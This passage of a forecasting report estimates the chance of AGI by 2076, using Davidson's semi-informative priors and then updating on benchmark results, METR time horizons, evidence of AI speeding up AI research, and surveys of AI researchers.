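The most important is the first-trial probability. Laplace's was 1/2, and Davidson's, taken from his four reference classes, is about 1/300.

The next is the number of *virtual successes*, his name for the imaginary successes. It controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is

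1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

If someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 per year and then sees fifty years of failure, her estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, which seems excessive, since fifty failures are not very surprising at odds of 1 in 100. With ten it barely changes, to 1/105, which would make sense only if she had begun with very firm knowledge of how hard the problem was. Davidson prefers between a half and one virtual success, and mostly uses one.

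The forecaster must also define a trial and choose a start date, before which failure is only weak evidence about the chance of success. Davidson's basic version starts in 1956 and counts each calendar year as a trial.

With one virtual success, each failed year simply adds one to the denominator. The chance of failing *m* more times in a row is a product that cancels as Laplace's did, and the chance of success in the next *m* years is

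*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson forecast from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036. With *N* = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, which rounds to the 4.2% he reports.

### The chance of AGI by 2076

Davidson's published tables don't include 2076, so the figures for that year in this section are this report's calculations from his inputs. The middle column below gives the chance of success in the first fifty years of research, as someone would have estimated it in 1956. The right-hand column gives the chance of success in the fifty years to 2076, after seventy years without success.

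| First-trial probability | First fifty years, seen from 1956 | 2027–2076, after seventy failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 41% |
| 1/50 | 51% | 30% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The starting estimate for the running question is therefore about 12%. Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities, 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives estimates from 4.5% to 23%.

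Seventy years of failure have lowered the central estimate by only about two percentage points. The sooner a forecaster expected success, the more those years should lower their estimate. A forecaster who in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 3,000 years has learned almost nothing from the first seventy. The common argument that AGI must be very unlikely because people have tried for so long is therefore weak. It is a good reply to someone who was sure of success by 1980, but it supports a very low estimate only for someone who started with a low one.

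The probability of success by 2076 falls below 1% only if *N* is above roughly 4,900, well above the 3,000 that Davidson already finds hard to justify. If *N* stays at 300, it would take about 4,650 years of failure before the probability of success in the next fifty years fell below 1%.

The other inputs matter less. Assuming half a virtual success lowers the estimate from 12% to about 10%, and assuming two raises it to 13%. Starting the count in 2000, when a machine with roughly the brain's computing power first became affordable for a very large project, also gives 13%.

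A very early start date is the one choice that seems to favour the sceptic, and it does so only if every year counts equally. If the count begins in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the beginning of civilisation, there are about 7,000 failures and the chance of AGI by 2076 drops to 0.7%. But a year in the Bronze Age was not an attempt equal to 2026, so Davidson again gives earlier years less weight, by population, economic growth or technological progress. He finds that everything before 1956 amounts to between 139 and 220 modern years. With those extra failures, the estimate for 2076 is 8–9%.

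A forecaster who is unsure of *N* should also use the record to update the weight she gives each value. The sceptic who estimated 6% spread his weight over three rates. Seventy years of failure had a probability of about 99% under the lowest rate, 1 in 5,000, and 81% under the highest, 1 in 300, so his weights should shift a little towards the lower rates. Together, the two adjustments reduce his estimate from 6% to about 4.6%, which is still several times the threshold for a negligible probability.

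### If AGI might be impossible

Every version so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying for long enough. Some sceptics think it never will, and the model can include that possibility. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% prior probability to AGI being impossible and uses *N* = 300 otherwise. Seventy years of failure would be certain if AGI is impossible and would have an 81% probability if it is possible. By the odds rule, the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 10% to 12%. Including this possibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2076 from 12% to about 10.5%.

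To get below 1% in this way, the forecaster must start out about 90% sure that AGI is impossible. An argument from principle would have to be very strong to justify that confidence. Davidson notes that most relevant experts think AGI is feasible, and that humans show general intelligence is possible. The human brain does not prove that software can match it at no greater cost, but it does make 90% confidence that software cannot do so hard to defend.

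Davidson also tests high first-trial probabilities by considering the possibility that AGI is impossible. If someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, the failures through 2020 raise that 20% to 67%. He finds such a large shift implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

### Counting research and computing power

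A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and tens of thousands do now. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial.

One is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that the field has accumulated. He gets it from a standard economic model of research:

rate of progress = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Evidence from twentieth-century research suggests that *φ* is below 1. In that case, each 1% increase in the field's accumulated research raises *A* by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when *φ* is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that each 1% increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He rejects the simpler choice of counting every researcher-year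 as one trial because, in a fast-growing field, it would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, which a forecaster as uncertain as his could not justify.

He then compares AI with an ordinary field. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. At 11% growth, a year of AI research contains roughly two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field, which raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

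The gain over fifty years depends on how long the growth lasts. If it stayed at 11% until 2076, the chance of AGI by then would be about 21%, but the number of researchers would have to grow more than 180-fold. If it slowed to 4% after 2036, as Davidson assumes in his longer projections, the chance would be about 15%. The increase over 12% is modest because fast growth adds future trials but also means that more trials have already failed.

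His other definition of a trial uses *compute*, the amount of calculation used to develop an AI system. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used on a single system. The price of a calculation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall by two more by 2036. He also expected spending to rise. GPT-3, the largest system he considered, had cost about $4.6 million to train. His cautious case for 2036 was $100 million for the largest training run, and his aggressive case was $100 billion.

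To set a first-trial probability for these trials, he has to decide how much a doubling of compute is worth compared with a doubling of research. OpenAI had found that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. The field's accumulated research roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute. This gives 7% for 2036 in the cautious case and 13% in the aggressive one.

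He also tries biological anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs in its first thirty years, or all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. He admits that these are more speculative, and they raise his central compute-based estimate to 15%.

### Davidson's combined forecast

Davidson's final forecast starts by giving each of the three kinds of trial a 30% weight and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%. It then updates all the weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020.

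| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on compute trials | None | 30% | 40% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also puts most of its weight on a start date of 2000, which removes much of the evidence from failure. Davidson calls the low and high cases quite extreme because each combines several pessimistic or several optimistic inputs.

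His forecast is now six years old, and AGI has not arrived. He calculated that if there was still no AGI by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. The drop is large because the model had spread its probability fairly evenly over the sixteen years to 2036, and about a third of them would have passed.

The effect on 2076 is smaller. Epoch AI lists his central forecast as about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which implies roughly 16% by 2076. Removing the probability assigned to the years up to 2026 leaves about 12%. The elaborate version and the one-line formula agree because the extra trials from growing research and compute roughly offset the chance that AGI is impossible and the slower growth he expects after 2036. Both use the same 1/300, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

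### The objections, and how much they change

The most natural objection is that the chance of success cannot have been the same every year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because a long series of discoveries had to come first. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, and discusses it most fully in his reply to two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

His best answer is to add the missing feature to the model by supposing that AGI consists of several independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. The annual chance then starts near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. If he keeps the total chance over the first hundred years the same, dividing AGI into two parts raises his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and dividing it into a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The estimate rises because some of the probability that the simple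 model assigned to the 1950s and 1960s moves to later decades. Versions in which the parts must come in a fixed order also give results within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years of research.

This reply depends on not knowing how many parts remain. Suppose instead that three parts were still unsolved in 2020, and that each had started with Laplace's generous 50% chance of being solved in the first year. The chance of finishing all three is only 0.8% by 2036, but 22% by 2120. Davidson distrusts the assumption behind such low figures that the parts are independent, because it implies that even if researchers had solved 997 parts out of 1,000, we would learn nothing from their success about how hard the last three were.

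Another academic reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability to express this kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get 50% for heads, but after ten tails in a row, only someone who didn't know the coin was fair would lower that probability. The model captures part of this difference through the number of virtual successes, which reflects how readily someone would change their estimate. Spreading weight over several versions of the model, as Davidson does, captures a little more. But "12%" alone doesn't show how weak the evidence behind it is, which is a good reason to quote it with the range from 4.5% to 23%.

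The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the work and was concerned with its presentation. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. The version Davidson published three months later has a table of its main inputs near the beginning and a tool that lets readers enter their own.

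Readers will need that tool because the inputs are subjective, including the weights, which Davidson set by intuition. He defends the method as a way to find out which beliefs a forecast depends on. Someone who insists on a 1% chance by 2076, for example, has to defend a first-trial probability near 1 in 4,900, because seventy years of failure aren't enough to justify that forecast. A more serious problem is that he had not tested the method on historical cases. He suggests collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking how well his approach would have predicted them. Without such a test, nobody knows whether events the method gives a 12% chance happen 12% of the time.

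The last objection is that the model doesn't account for how close researchers are to AGI. It is a forecast for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how many people worked on AI, how much compute they used, and that they had not yet built AGI. This person could not tell a deep-learning breakthrough from a decade of stagnation. Davidson concedes that this makes the near-term figures too high, since anyone who looks at current systems may be able to rule out AGI for a few years.

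For a date fifty years away, this correction is small. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2030 lowers the 12% estimate for 2076 to 11%, and ruling it out before the end of 2036 lowers the estimate to 9.5%. Evidence that the field is advancing quickly could raise the estimate by much more, and Davidson says that the more confident someone is in such evidence, the less she should rely on his model.

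## Weighing the progress of deep learning against the starting estimate

Suppose the person who went into isolation in 1956 comes out at the end of 2026, with her estimate at 12%, and finds that AI systems can prove theorems and write software. To apply the odds rule, she needs to judge how many times more likely this much progress is if AGI arrives by 2076 than if it doesn't.

The battery engineer could get her ratio by counting how many earlier designs had passed the durability test. AI has only one history, so a forecaster has to judge the ratio. The forecaster can still break that judgement into smaller ones and find out which matters most.

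### Building a likelihood ratio

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's formula assigns about 4 of the 12 percentage points to the fifteen years through 2041 and about 8 to the next thirty-five. The forecaster can then ask how likely we would be to see today's systems if AGI arrives in the first period, in the second, or not by 2076. The figures in the third column below are only examples.

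| Possibility | Before the evidence | Chance of progress like today's | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2041 | 4% | 50% | 16% |
| AGI between 2042 and 2076 | 8% | 20% | 13% |
| No AGI by the end of 2076 | 88% | 10% | 71% |

To fill the last column, she multiplies the two figures before it in each row and divides by the sum of the three products. The first row gets the highest chance because a field fifteen years from its goal should already have made a lot of progress, while one forty-five years away might have made much less.

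In this example, the average probability of seeing today's progress is 30% if AGI will arrive by 2076 and 10% if it won't. This ratio of 3 raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2076 from 12% to 29%. The probability also shifts toward earlier dates. Two-thirds of the original 12% fell after 2041, but more than half of the new 29% falls before it.

The 10% in the bottom row matters most. If she lowers it to 3%, the ratio becomes 10 and the estimate rises to 58%. If she raises it to 30%, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 12%. The bottom number also limits how large the ratio can be, because the probability on top of the fraction can't exceed 100%. Anyone who claims a ratio of 100 must think that a world without AGI before 2077 had at most a 1% chance of producing the systems we have now.

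| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1/3 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |
| 4.5% | 1.5% | 12% | 32% |
| 12% | 4% | 29% | 58% |
| 23% | 9% | 47% | 75% |

A forecaster who starts at 1% and accepts a ratio of 3 ends at about 3%, which is no longer negligible. To stay below 1%, she would need to have started below about 1 in 300, which requires a first-trial probability of roughly 1 in 15,000. If she started at 12%, she would need evidence more than thirteen times as probable without AGI as with it to get below 1%.

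"Progress like today's" has to cover everything known about current systems, including what they fail at. Counting only their successes will make the ratio too high, and counting only their failures will make it too low.

### Results on tests with clear answers

When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% through the same kind of minimal interface. ARC Prize had also recorded how many moves about 500 members of the public needed, and had expected people to keep needing fewer than machines. With OpenAI's memory features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

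The speed of the rise is harder to interpret than the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how switching on the same kind of memory features tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that software, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort through the minimal interface. If these figures are right, then before September models could already play many of the games well, and their low early scores partly reflected how little they could carry forward between moves. The forecaster should therefore give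 more weight to what the models can do in these games than to how fast the official score rose.

AI performance in mathematics has jumped similarly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second from 43, because Epoch AI corrected the collection in between. Wrong answer keys would have lowered the earlier score, but they could not explain most of a rise of more than 90 points. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

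Scores like these are weak evidence of how much work a system can do unaided. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure that with a *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the time the AI system takes, which is usually much less than a person would need.

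*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, down from 165 with the old set. The change came partly from lower estimates for old models, which fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours.

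In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the system often fails. If the system succeeds at nearly all of them, the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond most of the data. Opus 4.6 already showed this problem, as its estimate of twelve hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" is therefore evidence of strong performance on these tasks, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

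A tenfold increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons up to half an hour, but it can't explain the later growth from half an hour to several hours.

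Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so the gains don't depend on one company's secrets.

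### Results on real work

A computer can check the answers to all these tests, which also makes the skills they measure easier to train. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in mathematics and programming, but less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

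*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements, which include longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that performance on checkable tasks was still improving exponentially. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That level is still low for a system that should be able to do virtually any cognitive task.

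Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had found the same weakness in July. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers can't establish a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since. But the study tests whether specialists would accept the work, which a benchmark with an answer key does not.

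AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents' success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

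When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. That would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the tools still need a researcher to direct them. The cost clause in the definition of AGI may therefore be harder to meet than the test scores suggest.

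The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He calculates that AI can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI with 80% success. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for faulty tools and impossible tasks. Projections from test scores give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR's time horizons assume a person new to the job, and an expert who knows the project may finish ten times faster, but Naam's gaps are larger than tenfold. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Even so, progress does not seem to have stalled, since success on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months by OpenAI's own estimate.

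The choice of 80% matters because 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons in METR's original paper. For Opus 4.6 the gap was about tenfold, with horizons of twelve hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% in Metavert's copy of the data. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 70 minutes, and many would want better than 80%. But a 50% success rate is more useful than it sounds. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks it always completes can hand those over with some confidence. METR also finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at higher success rates, though it has too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

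### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Any sign that AI systems speed up AI research is especially important to a forecaster, because future years would then contain more progress than past ones. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range METR thought plausible, 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's very uncertain guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The rest of the case is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

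Outsiders have proposed other explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Naam suggests that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It also concedes that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

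OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may differ in how much they have sped up, or in how they measured it. A sensible forecaster would accept that AI now speeds up some research but leave the size of the effect open, especially since doubling the pace of work on checkable tasks doesn't double the pace of everything AGI requires.

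### LeCun's objection, and the missing household robots

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports Yann LeCun's view that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text records only a small part of what people know about the world, and that an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world behaves to predict the results of its actions and plan. Children learn much of how the world behaves by watching and touching things before they can read. Computers mastered school examinations years ago, but no robot can yet tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, which fits his argument well.

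But the definition of AGI used here leaves out physical work. Household robots also need affordable hands and large amounts of data on physical movement, and a shortage of either would hold them back however well the software could reason. Their slow progress should lower the ratio only to the extent that it comes from a defect that would also stop software from doing mental work. On that question, the ARC-AGI-3 results count somewhat against LeCun's view. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out compact sets of logical rules for unfamiliar games, wrote them in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. Those games are far simpler and more predictable than a kitchen or a company, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

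If LeCun is right that language models contribute nothing towards AGI, their progress is irrelevant, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate returns to its starting value of 12%. His objection is not a reason to go lower, because the forecast covers software of any kind, including the world-modelling systems he favours. To justify a lower estimate, a sceptic would need to show that work on language models will delay the right approach by decades, or that no approach will work.

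### Three ways to count the evidence wrongly

If a forecaster gives ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, the time horizons and Epoch AI's index a ratio of 3 each and multiplies them, she gets 81, which raises her 12% to 92%. Multiplying is valid only if the four results are independent both in the case where AGI arrives by 2076 and in the case where it doesn't. They are far from independent, because the same improvements in the same models raise all four. Naam describes a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. At 15 points a year, it would double about every four months. A forecaster who knows the index could have predicted most of the growth in time horizons, so once she has counted the index, she should give the horizons a ratio close to 1.

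The remedy is to ask how surprising each new result is, given the results already counted. By that standard, another high score in mathematics adds less than a useful test designed by an AI system would, because performance on such tasks has lagged behind the index. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing many imperfect indicators, but they warn that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions leak into training data. Scores can then rise together for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

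A forecaster can also count growth in compute twice. One version of Davidson's model counts increases in compute as trials, so its forecast already includes the expected growth in computing power. Someone who uses that version can't raise the forecast again merely because companies built bigger systems. But if a tenfold increase in compute produced much more capable models than she expected from an increase of that size, that is new evidence, and she can update on it. The simple calendar-year calculation doesn't include compute, so a forecaster who starts there may count its growth once.

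Finally, people can mistake a test score for the ability to do a job. METR gives three reasons why a system with an eight-hour horizon can't automate every job made up of eight-hour days. Its human testers know as little about each project as a new employee would. Most of its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. And most jobs involve other people, as well as goals that no program can score. The agents scored substantially lower when METR had people assess their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

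A model could score 100% on an accounting test and still be unable to replace an accountant. The test might ask it to find the error in a set of books, with all the documents supplied. An accountant also has to notice that a document is missing, persuade a colleague to send it, and remember in March what the client said in November. The test is still useful, because a system that can't find the error can't do the job. A rising score means that one obstacle is being removed, but it doesn't show how many are left.

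### What would justify a high or a low ratio

The case for a ratio of 10 starts from how general the methods are. Earlier AI successes usually came from programs built for one purpose, such as playing chess. A single model can now do mathematics, write software and learn unfamiliar games. If AGI were still more than fifty years away, a forecaster might have expected this approach to fail outside a few fields by now. AI systems also help to improve their successors, and together these developments look like what one would expect shortly before AGI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reason in roughly this way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculate that METR's estimate, if correct, puts AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of a very fast scenario that members of the group published in 2025.

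That argument assumes that few possible worlds contain today's AI but no AGI by 2076. A sceptic can describe one in which reinforcement learning can eventually train AI to do anything a computer can grade, but nobody finds an equally good way to train judgement, long-term memory or the ability to notice that a question is the wrong one. Companies report extraordinary results in mathematics and programming, agents do the engineering for research papers that specialists reject, and nobody's job disappears entirely. Up to 2026, this world would look a lot like ours. If such worlds are common, the probability of today's progress without AGI might be 25%, and the ratio in the first table would fall to 1.2, which would raise the 12% estimate only to 14%.

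AI has improved at real work more slowly than the mathematics scores imply, but faster than we would expect in the sceptic's world, where progress has stalled on everything that computers can't grade. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, but their success rate doubled within the year. Models design poor tests of AI systems, but better ones than they used to.

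A ratio of about 3 seems reasonable given this record, and anything from a little above 1 to about 10 is defensible. The upper end requires trusting conclusions whose main evidence Anthropic redacted. A ratio well below 1 is hard to defend because it would mean that today's systems are more likely to appear in a world without AGI by 2076 than in a world with it. Someone who had expected AGI by 2020 or never could hold that view, but few sceptics expected that.

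### If growth in compute has to slow

Much of the recent progress came with rapid growth in spending on chips and data centres, and Mother Jones notes that this growth may not continue. If AI spending started at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed total world output within five years. Long before then, growth would have to slow to the pace that cheaper chips and the wider economy allow.

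A narrower version of the argument concerns reinforcement learning. Companies used to devote only a small share of their compute to it, so they could increase that share very quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. After that, the compute spent on it can grow only as fast as total compute. The post nevertheless concluded that the pace suggested a median of three years to AGI. METR's researchers, by contrast, saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, data or compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that they had changed their minds several times and were not confident.

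If growth in compute must slow, we should expect the annual chance of AGI to be higher now and lower later, because researchers can try many more untried system sizes in a year when compute grows several times over than in a year of slow growth. The constant annual chance used earlier would not reflect this difference.

As an illustration, suppose that the annual chance is 5% for ten years and then 1% for forty. The probability that AGI fails to arrive in all fifty years is

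0.95^10 × 0.99^40 = 0.599 × 0.669 = 0.40

so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2076 is about 60%. A sceptic might put the annual chance at 1% for the first ten years and 0.3% for the next forty. The probability of no AGI is then

0.99^10 × 0.997^40 = 0.904 × 0.887 = 0.80

and the chance of arrival is about 20%. Neither set of rates comes from data.

In the first illustration, 40 of the 60 percentage points fall within the first ten years. If 2036 ended without AGI, the chance of AGI in the remaining forty years would be only 33%. In the sceptic's version, it would fall from 20% to 11%. These forecasters would therefore lower their estimates far more after ten more years of failure than Davidson's did after the first seventy.

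The expected slowdown is a good reason to reject forecasts that extend the current pace to 2076, but it gives little support for dismissing AGI by then. Even if the sceptic assumed that all progress towards AGI would stop for good at the end of 2036, her estimate of 1% a year would add up to nearly 10% by that point. To get below 1% overall, she would have to put the annual chance below about 0.1% during a decade in which she expects compute to grow faster than it ever will again.

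A deliberate slowdown, by contrast, would mostly delay progress. Anthropic's chief executive has asked the industry to slow its pace. If governments or companies held back the largest training runs for ten years, the money and the unexplored system sizes would still be there afterwards. Much of the probability lost from the 2030s would move to the 2040s, and most of it would still fall before the end of 2076 unless the restraint lasted for decades.

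## What surveys and forecasting panels say, and how forecasts have fared

With a likelihood ratio of 3, the forecaster's estimate for 2076 was 29%, and other ratios she could defend gave estimates from just above 12% to 58%. Many people have made forecasts from much the same evidence, so she can check hers against theirs. Few give a probability for 2076 and most define AGI differently than she does, so she first has to convert each forecast to her own event and date. If a large gap remains, she needs to find out whether the others know something she doesn't or only judged the same evidence differently.

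### What AI researchers have answered since 2022

AI Impacts has now run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest one. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

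| Answers from | Researchers | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The two dates for 2022 come from different publications. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives a wait of 37 years, which means 2059, while Grace and colleagues call 2047 thirteen years earlier than the previous result.)

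The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in 2016 and had barely moved by 2022. It then came forward by more than a decade in fourteen months, and by another five years in the next fourteen. If it kept moving at the most recent rate, then by early 2028 the forecast would be for arrival that same year. Extrapolating like this is a poor way to forecast AGI, but the pattern points to a possible fault in the surveys. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year already has a reason to do so now, so good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that researchers have been slow to react to good results, but the evidence is limited because three is a small number and the surveyed population also changed. AI Impacts drew its 2022 sample from two publication venues and its 2023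 sample from six.

For the running question, the task wording gives a probability above 50% by 2076. Under the occupation wording, respondents in 2023 gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 30% by 2076. The 2024 answers would give a higher probability. Both events require more than AGI does, so both figures are minimums for AGI.

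Forecasts from the two wordings are slowly converging. The gap between them was more than a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 years in 2024, and Portfolio reports that the survey team still can't fully explain it. Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which a milestone will reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that such framing effects can shift a date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The method of combining answers also matters. A table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a median answer of 100 years for full automation in the 2016 survey, but the combined forecast from the same survey was 122 years.

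Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller, more recent survey, in which the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built.

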